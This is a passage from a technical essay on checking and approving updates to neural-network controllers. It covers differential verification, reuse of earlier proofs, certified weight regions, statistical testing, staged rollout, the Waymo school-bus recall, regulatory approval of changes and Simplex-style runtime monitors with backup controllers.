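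Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced differential verification in 2020. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built a newer version of it into a tool called VeryDiff. They tested it on pruned networks, from which a program has removed units or connections to save computing time. One set of tasks was to check whether removing 5 to 30 percent of the units from the 45 collision-avoidance networks could change any score by more than 0.05. Another was to check whether removing 5 percent of the units from a digit reader could change any of its scores by more than 1. Every tool had two minutes per task.

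| Tool | Proofs on aircraft networks (306 tasks) | Proofs on the digit reader (701 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| VeryDiff without tracking the difference | 149 | 23 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |

Tracking the difference hardly mattered for the aircraft networks, probably because they have only five inputs, whose ranges a tool can split finely enough to make up for loose bounds. For the digit reader, which has 784 inputs, it increased the number of proofs fifteenfold. The comparison is a little unfair to α,β-CROWN, which normally uses a graphics processor but here ran on a single processor core.

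On the aircraft networks, VeryDiff also found 153 cases in which pruning had changed a score by more than 0.05, so it left only three tasks undecided. These counterexamples are useful because each is a specific situation that an engineer can replay in a simulator with both networks.

For a harder set of 3,200 tasks, Teuber and colleagues removed 21 or 51 percent of the connections from several digit-recognition networks and then retrained them. This set included the largest networks in the tests, which had three layers of 1,024 units. VeryDiff proved 484 of the tasks and found counterexamples for 310, leaving three quarters undecided. Without tracking the difference, it proved only 106.

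Tracking helped less as the weights of the two networks moved further apart, and it helped less with four layers than with two. The method is therefore best suited to small updates. It is poorly suited to retraining from a new seed, because it compares each unit with the one in the same position in the other network. Two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order, and the paired units then have nothing in common.

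Another limitation, according to Teuber and colleagues, is that no available tool of this kind has a sound argument that covers floating-point rounding errors. They therefore left quantised networks out of their tests, and they mention a separate tool, QEBVerif, for those networks.

### Proving that the choice stays the same

Some controllers take the action with the highest score. If an update changes each score by at most 0.05, such a controller is guaranteed to take the same action only where the highest score was more than 0.1 above the next highest before the update, because the highest score could fall by 0.05 while the next highest rises by 0.05.

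An engineer might prefer to check directly whether the two networks always choose the same action. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks does not help with this. On 2,400 tasks with networks that read digits, it slightly reduced the number of proofs, from 1,433 to 1,401, because the extra calculation took time. They argue that any differential method would have this problem, because the check must cover situations where the old network's two best actions are almost tied, and even a tiny possible difference between the networks could then change the choice.

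They therefore asked whether the new network makes the same choice whenever the old one is confident. Confidence here comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, z₂, ... into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in action i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ...).

If the controller's confidence in an action is at least δ, that action's score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 - δ)), which is about 2.2 for a confidence of 90 percent. If an update changes no score by more than 1, this lead shrinks by at most 2, so the controller still chooses the same action.

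On small networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 of 1,600 such tasks and found counterexamples for 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. Many of these disagreements are unsurprising because some of the pruned networks had lost half their accuracy, but they show how rarely this guarantee holds for a heavily pruned network. The guarantee also doesn't cover close decisions, which for a collision-avoidance system include the moments when it switches from one turn to another.

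### From actions to trajectories

Teuber and colleagues did not run any of their networks in a closed loop. An engineer can bound trajectories by using the proved difference as e in the growth bound and taking L from an analysis of the old loop.

Suppose the reactor's old rule has k = 0.3, so that L = 0.9, and engineers have proved that the deviation stays within 4 degrees. A differential proof then shows that a new network's action is within 0.05 degrees of the old one for every deviation up to 5 degrees. The two runs can never be more than 0.05/(1 - 0.9) = 0.5 degrees apart, so the new controller keeps the deviation within 4.5 degrees. This is inside the 5-degree range that the differential proof covers, so the proof applies throughout the run.

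If the original and updated controllers' actions could differ by 0.2 degrees, their runs could drift 2 degrees apart. The deviation might then reach 6 degrees, where nobody has bounded the difference between the actions, so the argument fails.

When the argument works, the engineer knows both that the new controller stays within a known range and that its behaviour stays within half a degree of behaviour operators already know.

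### Reusing the old proof

Incremental verification aims to reach the same answer as a new proof in less time. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this by saving the reasons why the old network could not violate its specification. The solver works through combinations of units being on or off. When a combination makes a violation impossible, the solver looks for the smallest part of it that still rules out the violation, called a minimal unsatisfiable core.

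In the earlier proof that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) never exceeds 1.5 when x is between -1 and 1, the solver can rule out a violation in each state of the first unit without considering whether the second is on or off. It can therefore store two short cores instead of four combinations.

Suppose an update changes the network to y = 1.1 ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The solver rechecks the two cores, finds upper bounds on y of 1 and 1.1, and needs no further search. If the update had raised the first weight to 1.6, the core for the case where the first unit is off would still hold. The solver would then search only the other half, where x = 1 gives y = 1.6 and breaks the limit.

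Li and Li tested this on quantised versions of the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 hidden units each and were the largest in the study. In 17 percent of the proofs, every core still held after quantisation, and in the rest at least 90 percent of the cores did. Reusing the cores made verification about 14 times faster on average and allowed the solver to finish about a third of the tasks that it could not finish from scratch.

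Pruning damaged the old proofs more. Li and Li removed a fifth of the connections from eight small digit-recognition networks and checked each network on four images. Reusing the old proofs made verification about 9 times faster on average, but in a sixth of the cases fewer than 20 percent of the cores remained valid. Three tasks took much longer than a new proof would have, because the old cores misdirected the search. Reuse also saved little time when the updated network violated its specification.

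Li and Li measured these speed-ups against a basic solver they wrote so that the search strategies of existing tools would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that this solver may be too slow overall. For networks of this size, running one of the leading VNN-COMP tools from scratch might well be faster than reusing a proof in their solver. They suggest combining their method with a faster tool, which would better test its practical value.

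The proofs for quantised networks use the rounded weights but assume exact arithmetic, so they do not account for rounding inside the chip. A reused proof, like a new one, covers only the old specification.

### Certifying a region of weights

The reactor's controller, which has separate settings above and below the target, is stable whenever both k₁ and k₂ lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Engineers who know this range don't need to analyze each update separately. They can retrain the controller in any way they like and approve the result if both settings are within the range. If training proposes k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.15, they can raise k₂ to 0.25 to keep the reactor stable.

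Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such regions for neural networks. They look for a connected region around the trained weights in which every network meets a performance requirement. In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The program finds it as follows:

1. It starts with a box around the trained weights.
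2. For each example in a data set, it passes the weight intervals through the network. This gives the lowest score that the right answer could get from any network in the box, and the highest score that each wrong answer could get.
3. It counts the example as correct only if the right answer wins even in this worst case. The total is a lower limit on the accuracy of every network in the box.
4. It adjusts the box to make it as large as possible while keeping that limit above the required accuracy.
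5. At the end, it checks the finished box once more.

The fourth step maximises

size(T) + λ(δ - E(T)),

where T is the box, δ is the permitted error rate and E(T) is the upper limit on the error of any network inside it. (During the search, the program uses a smooth substitute for the error rate, because it needs slopes.) The program takes turns adjusting the box and the penalty λ, which grows as long as E(T) exceeds δ.

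After that, engineers can update the network with any training method and any data. If a weight ends up outside its interval, the program moves it to the nearer end. The updated network needs no new proof, because the existing proof covers every network in the box.

The requirement concerns average performance on a type of data, but engineers have only a sample of that data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a safety margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. If a box's worst-case accuracy is 95 percent on the sample, then with that margin it is guaranteed to be at least about 90 percent on the data as a whole.

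None of the tests was a control task. The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs, hate speech and product or social-media sentiment, and learned new categories or new kinds of text with each update. Only the digit classifier, a small network with two convolutional layers and one other layer, had intervals for all its weights. In the larger image and language models, the updates changed only a small classifier at the end. Uncertainty in the output grows with every layer, so the weights in a deep network's early layers may be allowed to change so little that they are effectively frozen.

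Computing a safe region takes little time at this scale. On two successive digit tasks, training with the region took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The bigger problem is that a safe region can prevent the network from learning. After a digit reader had learned one pair of digits, updates inside its safe region reached only 20 percent accuracy on the next pair. Using some data from the next task to decide which weights could change the most raised this to 73 percent. Engineers can do the same if they already know what the next update is for, but many updates respond to something nobody expected.

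The largest box is not always the most useful, because the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly matter and leave the important weights almost fixed. The program therefore saves boxes during the search and lets engineers choose among them when the update arrives.

A certified region also covers changes other than retraining. If every interval extends at least 1/32 to either side of the trained weight, rounding the weights to multiples of 1/16 keeps the network inside the region. The engineer would still have to allow for rounding in the chip's intermediate sums.

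Average accuracy is a weak safety requirement for a controller. If an update doubled the collision-avoidance networks' near-collision rate from one in 88,000 encounters, the share of safe encounters would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points, far less than the margin for sampling error. A controller would need a region of weights in which every network meets a requirement in every state, such as making a Lyapunov function decrease at each step. This is easy for the reactor. For a neural network, the bounds would have to cover all states and all permitted weights at once, which would make them looser still.

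### Controllers that stay stable whatever their weights

Another approach builds the guarantee into the controller's structure. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) starts from a plant that is already stable, by itself or with a conventional controller, and adds a neural controller that contains a model of this plant. At each step the controller predicts the measurement and subtracts the prediction from the actual value. The difference is the disturbance, which is the neural network's only input.

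Engineers choose a type of network whose output dies away whenever its input does, whatever its weights. The network's input is a disturbance calculated from a model of the plant. If the model is exact, this calculated disturbance does not depend on the network's earlier actions, so those actions cannot return through the input and build up. The loop therefore stays stable, even if training stops halfway.

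A one-weight version shows how much this guarantee leaves open. Suppose a conventional rule with k = 0.5 already stabilises the reactor, and the added controller responds to each disturbance w with u = mw:

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + mw(t) + w(t+1).

With m = -0.7, a one-degree disturbance disappears at the next step. With m = 50, it first grows to 50.7 degrees and then shrinks by 30 percent per step. Both loops are stable, but the second would probably destroy the reactor. An engineer who retrains such a controller knows that disturbances will eventually die out, but still has to check how large the deviations become before they do.

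### Changing the controller while the plant is running

Switching between two stable controllers at the wrong moments can be dangerous. Suppose a plant has two temperature deviations, p and q. Under controller A, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0. Under controller B, the next p is 0 and the next q is 2p. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if the controllers alternate, starting with A at p = 0 and q = 1, the nonzero deviation doubles at every step. A makes p equal to 2, B then makes q equal to 4, and A then makes p equal to 8.

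Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, prove a condition under which switching is safe. It uses the gain of a system, a limit on the size of its whole output relative to the size of its whole input. An engineer may switch to a new controller when the state is no larger than ε, provided that

(gain of the plant) × (gain of the new controller + 1) × ε ≤ r.

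Here r is a budget for this switch. When a signal's size is measured as the square root of its summed squares, as in the paper's experiments, the squares of all the budgets must have a finite sum. The proof treats the state at the moment of switching as a new disturbance. The condition keeps the plant's response to that disturbance within r, so even infinitely many switches add only a finite amount.

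With the conventional rule in place, the reactor has a gain of 1/(1 - 0.7), or about 3.3. If the budget is 1 and the new controller has a gain of 2, the engineer has to wait until the deviation is at most 0.1 degrees before updating. If the new controller has a gain of 0.5, the deviation can be as large as 0.2 degrees. Engineers can instead try to update at fixed times and limit the new controller's gain to what the current state allows. If no gain is small enough, they keep the old controller.

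Saccani and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In one test, two robots passed through a narrow gap while a program retrained their shared controller every two steps. Over 50 runs, the average loss was 35 percent lower than with a network trained once beforehand, and 40 percent lower when sudden shocks hit the robots. The program treated obstacles only as a penalty in the loss, so the theorem does not rule out a collision.

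The guarantee in these tests also covers only disturbances that eventually fade. In another test, a robot followed a circle under constant disturbance, and the paper applies the theorem to this case by assuming that the disturbance ends when the simulation does. The paper leaves allowing for errors in the plant model to future work.

### Adding and removing parts of the plant

Model errors matter because they let the network's own actions affect its input. Suppose the reactor's true factor is 0.8 but the controller's model still uses 0.7. The calculated disturbance then includes a tenth of the previous deviation, and the loop becomes unstable when m exceeds 2. Retraining could raise m above 2, and the instability would not appear in a simulator that also uses 0.7.

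Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, give a condition that prevents this. The loop is stable if

(gain of the model error) × (gain of the plant + 1) × (gain of the neural controller) < 1.

In the reactor, the model error has a gain of 0.1 and the true plant has a gain of 5, so any m between -1.67 and 1.67 is safe. This range is somewhat narrower than necessary, but to calculate it the engineer needs only a limit on the model error, not its exact value.

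The paper mainly deals with larger configuration changes, in which operators add or remove whole units of a plant, such as the generating units of a small power grid. Each unit has its own neural controller, which exchanges signals with its neighbours' controllers. Conventional controllers must already keep the grid stable after every permitted change. The neural controllers then improve performance, and the gain of the network they form must stay below a set limit.

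What engineers must recertify depends on how they enforce this limit. One method gives each unit a gain limit based on the strength of its connections to its neighbours. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 form a chain, and operators remove unit 3 and connect a new unit 4 to unit 2. Only units 2 and 4 could need new gain limits, and unit 1 keeps its controller unchanged.

The other method uses a single bound on all the connections together. It can allow the controllers to act more strongly. In a two-unit example, it permitted gains of 0.46, compared with 0.37 and 0.38 under the neighbour-based method. However, a change anywhere generally means recomputing the bound and updating every unit. Engineers can avoid this if they know all the possible layouts in advance and certify the worst one, but the resulting limit is stricter.

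In a simulated direct-current microgrid, the neural controllers improved how the voltage settled after units joined or left and after the load changed. Units that stay in the grid keep their trained weights through such a change. But a new gain limit alters how strongly a unit's network responds to the same input, so the unit can behave differently without being retrained. Recertification establishes that the grid is still stable, but engineers need a simulation or measurement to find out how its voltage will now respond.

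## Testing and approving a changed controller

Most updates reach a plant without a proof, so engineers run the new controller many times and somebody decides whether the results are good enough. Testing runs the actual code and chip, works for controllers that take camera images as input, and does not require the plant's equations. But the results only apply to conditions like those tested, and ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of runs.

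### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all runs, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all free of failures is (1 - p)^n. If a given value of p makes this chance smaller than 5 percent, engineers can reject that value with 95 percent confidence after a clean test. Solving

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. After 3,000 clean runs, engineers can therefore claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4,700 runs.

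A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely before the test, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A controller that has passed 3,000 runs therefore has only about an even chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure.

Repeated testing of new candidates weakens the claim further. A controller that fails in 0.1 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of passing a 3,000-run test. If engineers retrain with a new seed after every failed test, and their first 20 candidates all fail at this rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them passes. Training several networks and keeping the best is still good advice, but the chosen network then needs a fresh test.

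Test runs are rarely independent. If engineers do 3,000 runs over 30 days, and failures depend only on the day's weather, they have tested only 30 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

For a controller that runs continuously, hours take the place of runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | With one plant | With 1,000 identical plants |
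|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The figure in the last row is familiar in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* cites a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, although the requirement excludes software faults. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Some methods extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli show that these would also require far too much testing.

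Running several separately written programs together improves reliability only to the extent that their failures are independent. Suppose two controllers each fail in one run in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same run about once in ten billion runs. If 1 percent of each controller's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a gap in shared training data, both fail in about one run in ten million.

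IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at its strictest level for continuous operation. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

A large fleet accumulates driving hours quickly. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, a summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that Waymo's driverless taxis were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is 100,000 hours a week. Three clean weeks would be enough for the first row of the table, but the last row would take about 575 years. The count restarts with every software release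 unless engineers can justify carrying over some of the old evidence.

### Reusing evidence about the old version

A record of operation without failures applies only to the controller and setting that produced it. A controller with new weights may fail in states that the old one handled safely, and the old record contains no runs of the new controller.

Assessors can still reuse part of the record if they commit to some relation between the two versions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work on systems that replace an older one or move to a new environment, where there is evidence that the new failure rate is no higher than the old. That work uses conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, assessors start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test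 results. In the conservative method, they state only the few beliefs they can defend and calculate with the least favourable prior consistent with them.

Suppose engineers accept that the old controller fails in at most 0.01 percent of runs, and are 90 percent sure that the new one fails no more often than that. They want to be 95 percent sure that the new one fails in at most 0.1 percent of runs. The least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly 0.01 percent and the other 10 percent just above 0.1 percent. After n clean runs of the new controller, the odds in favour of the claim are

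(0.9 × 0.9999^n) / (0.1 × 0.999^n).

The odds need to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 830 clean runs instead of 3,000. The engineers would need about 3,270 runs if they were only 50 percent sure about the update, and none if they were 95 percent sure.

All of the saving comes from confidence in the update, which itself needs evidence. If none of the last 30 updates made the controller worse, the 3/n rule limits the share of bad updates to about 10 percent. But this helps only if the next update is like those 30, which is hard to judge when nobody can interpret the network. A differential proof that the actions have barely changed, together with a growth bound for the old loop, would be much stronger evidence.

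Recent work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) covers tests that may influence one another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of priors. These results help assessors avoid overconfident calculations, but assessors may still be mistaken in believing that the new version is no worse than the old one.

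### Simulated plants and rare failures

Simulation lets engineers test a changed controller thousands of times. A digital twin is a simulator that engineers calibrate to one plant and update with its measurements. They can use it to run the old and new controllers through the same disturbances, so any difference in the outcome comes from the change. They can also simulate emergencies that nobody would create in a real plant.

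However, a test with no failures in the twin only puts an upper bound on the failure rate in the twin. If the real plant differs from the twin, a controller that passes a million simulated runs can still fail every real one. The Darmstadt policy did better than the old rules in simulation but worse in the real building.

Changing the controller makes this problem worse, because the new controller may take the plant into states that the old one never reached, where nobody has compared the twin with the real plant.

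Random simulation is also a slow way to find rare failures, so engineers look for them deliberately. With importance sampling, they simulate dangerous conditions much more often than they really occur and then correct for this. Suppose a drone fails only in strong gusts, which occur in one flight in 10,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 flights, all with a strong gust, and 20 fail. The overall failure rate is then

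(20/1,000) × (1/10,000) = 2 in a million.

Ordinary simulation would need about ten million flights to produce 20 failures. But the calculation leaves out failures in calm air. If the old controller failed only in gusts and an update created a new fault in calm air, engineers who kept the old sampling plan would miss the fault and report a failure rate that is too low.

An optimisation program can also search for conditions that make the controller fail. This can find a fault very quickly, but it doesn't give a failure rate. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety, as SobolBox's wrong answers in the verification competition showed.

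### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Before a new controller takes over, engineers can run it alongside the old one. Both receive live measurements, but only the old controller's actions reach the plant, and a program records where the two disagree. This tests the new controller with real sensors and delays without endangering anyone. The operators at Yokkaichi used a form of this test before they let the policy set the valves directly.

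Silent running, like a comparison on recorded measurements, leaves out feedback because the new rule's outputs are not applied. Suppose the reactor's old rule has k = 1 and keeps the deviation within 0.01 degrees. A new rule with k = 2.3 would disagree with it by at most 0.013 degrees, which looks negligible in the log. Once in charge, however, the new rule would multiply the deviation by -1.1 at every step, so the deviation would grow. The log can also exaggerate a difference. For example, two good drivers may steer very differently because they pass an obstacle on opposite sides, although neither has made a mistake.

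In a staged release, engineers install the update on a few machines, watch them, and gradually add more. If a fault occurs in 3 out of every n relevant encounters on average, a stage with n such encounters has a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Only relevant encounters count toward n. Self-driving taxis running an update in July, for example, would meet hardly any school buses, however far they drove.

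Engineers take longer to notice that an existing kind of incident has become more common. If they expect two incidents during a stage and count four, the update may well not be the cause, because chance alone produces four or more about 14 percent of the time. If they expect ten and count twenty, chance is a poor explanation, because it produces twenty or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. A chemical plant with a single column can't try the new controller on a small group of machines first, so its engineers can only limit how long the controller runs or how far it may move the valves.

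Rollback means reinstalling the previous version. It is quick if engineers have kept that version and it still works with the rest of the system, but it does not undo what the new controller has done to the plant. If a new controller has let the reactor's deviation reach 6 degrees, going back to the decision tree, whose limit is 5 degrees, will not save the reactor. Rollback also removes any improvements that came in the same release, and it cannot start until someone notices a problem.

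### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall over stopped school buses is an unusually well-documented case of a software change that went wrong. US drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In some encounters, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December and which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped, so the car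 drove on.

The fault therefore came from a new part working together with an old one. Suppose a car moves whenever the estimated chance that it is blocking someone exceeds 50 percent. If the old method gives 45 percent in some encounter and the new one gives 55, the car now moves, although the new estimate may be more accurate. Testing the predictions alone would not reveal this change in the car's behavior.

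The dates show how long detection can take:

- In mid-September, Waymo installed the release widely.
- On 22 September, the first known incident took place, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.
- In October, engineers who were looking into a rise in such incidents identified the cause.
- On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed the fix in stages.

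The affected software was therefore in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began installing the fix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. The fix reversed the priority so that staying stopped for the bus came first. It also included other changes to behaviour around school buses. Waymo says it validated the fix before installing it, but gives no details of the tests.

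Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations when it complained that five of them had occurred after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the fix, since installation continued until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused and called its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

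In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them around seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three further violations after that. Such a test can show whether the cars recognise each type of bus, but it is a poor way to estimate a rare failure rate. Even if each car had met each bus 20 times without a mistake, those 280 encounters would only have ruled out failure rates above about 1 percent.

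The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, describes a later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

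Here the car waited and a worker gave it the wrong answer, whereas in the fault that Waymo had described in its recall report, the software itself decided that the car was in the way. An engineer who tested only the driving software might have found nothing wrong. But the worker's mistake may not be the whole explanation, because the software relied on a person for a decision that it could perhaps have made from its own cameras.

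The NTSB called its March 2026 account preliminary and had not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has since added a 25 March incident to the investigation. When the investigation opened, the safety researcher Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

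The regulator opened its current inquiry into the fix in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said that every car had the fix. This could be true even if the fix prevented most violations, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars illegally passed ten buses a month in the two months before the fix was complete, and two a month in the year or so since. There would be 20 incidents before the fix and about 24 after it, even though the monthly rate fell by 80 percent.

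Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator keeps the total counts confidential, so the real rates are not public. It also quotes Waymo as saying that the company has received no citations since March. The record does establish that the fix did not end the violations.

The case is less clear as evidence about learned controllers, because Waymo's recall report does not specify whether the new prediction method was a neural network or how large the change was. The public record may therefore never show whether a learned component or a small change was responsible. The regulator, NHTSA, did ask for the relevant details in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), telling Waymo to list every related design change since March 2020, with the date, the reason, and the software versions before and after.

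The case is good evidence that engineers can miss how a change in one part of a driving system affects another. It is weaker evidence that such systems are opaque, because Waymo's engineers found a clear explanation within weeks of looking for one.

In another recall, Waymo had no obviously safe version to go back to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The report covers systems going back to March 2022 and doesn't identify a release that introduced the fault. After six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing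 a software fix on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Restricting where a controller may operate is safer in the short term than rushing out a fix, but the May incidents showed that engineers can lift the restriction too early.

### Which changes need new evidence

Waymo did not need federal approval for its August release because US vehicle makers certify their own products. The regulator intervenes when it suspects a defect. Other fields require prior approval for some changes, but which changes need it varies by field.

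The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for certain changes in advance. Some of these devices are controllers, such as insulin pumps that set their own dose. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

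Like a certified region of weights, such a plan defines in advance which updates are acceptable. But the region comes with a proof that covers every network inside it, while the plan relies on tests of each new version. A plan that permits retraining must therefore limit how many candidates the manufacturer may test on the same data, or a bad one may eventually pass by luck.

European aviation rules classify a design change by its effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Otherwise it is major, even if it took little work. Organisations with the right approval can sign off minor changes themselves, while major ones generally go to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Engineers cannot work out beforehand how a change will affect an opaque controller, so they may need much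 of the evidence for approval just to decide which category applies.

EASA has begun to write more specific rules for AI. Its 2024 concept paper covers models that stay fixed after approval, but not ones that keep learning in service. In November 2025 it published a first set of detailed, non-binding proposals on AI trustworthiness, and it took comments on them until February 2026.

For power stations, waterworks and factories, the closest equivalent is guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with Australian and other partner agencies. It advises operators to test AI systems before relying on them and to make sure people can step in. The guidance is voluntary and creates no approval process, so unless another regulator has set its own rules,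 the operator decides whether a new discount factor or a reworded instruction needs new tests.

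## Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can keep a plant safe without predicting what its learned controller will do. They place a simple program, called a runtime monitor, between the controller and the plant. The monitor checks each action before it takes effect and, if necessary, switches to a backup controller while the backup can still return the plant to safety. Engineers then need proofs about the monitor and the backup, but not about the learned controller.

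The best-known design that pairs a monitor with a backup controller is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one, allow it only to rearrange the items, and quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program, so the list always ends up sorted.

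A monitor often cannot determine whether a control action is the right one, so Sha's monitor instead checks whether the action would keep the plant in a state that the backup controller can handle. If it would, the monitor allows the action, even if it looks odd. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

Suppose the reactor's valve can again change the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, so a backup can recover from any deviation x under 5 degrees. The monitor therefore accepts an action u only if

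-5 < 1.2x + u < 5.

At a deviation of 4 degrees, an action of +0.5 would lead to a deviation of 5.3 degrees, so the monitor rejects it and the backup acts. An action of -0.1 would lead to 4.7 degrees, and the monitor accepts it even though the reactor is getting hotter. At the next step, the learned controller's action must be below -0.64 degrees, or the backup will act.

This guarantee does not depend on the learned controller's weights, so retraining cannot invalidate it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to keep the plant safe, not do the learned controller's job. If no simple formula describes the recoverable states, the monitor can compute reachable sets while the plant runs, provided the calculation finishes in time.

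Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle. The same arrangement works for a learned controller, although neither of these is learned.

### How early the monitor must act

Consider a monitor that brakes a car for an obstacle. Let v be the car's speed, a its deceleration under full braking, and t the time between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. The car travels vt before it starts to slow down and v²/(2a) while braking, so the monitor must act at a distance of at least

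d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

Now suppose someone sets the assumed deceleration to 6, but the brakes still deliver 5. The monitor waits until the obstacle is 43.3 metres away, which is 6.7 metres too late, and the car hits it at about 8 m/s. The monitor is therefore sensitive to its settings, but anyone with the formula can calculate the effect of an error beforehand:

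| Error | Distance at which the monitor acts | Too late by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 m | – |
| Deceleration set to 6 m/s² instead of 5 | 43.3 m | 6.7 m |
| Reaction time set to 0.3 s instead of 0.5 | 46.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Speed sensor reads 19 m/s instead of 20 | 45.6 m | 4.4 m |
| Distance sensor reads 3 m too far | 47.0 m | 3.0 m |

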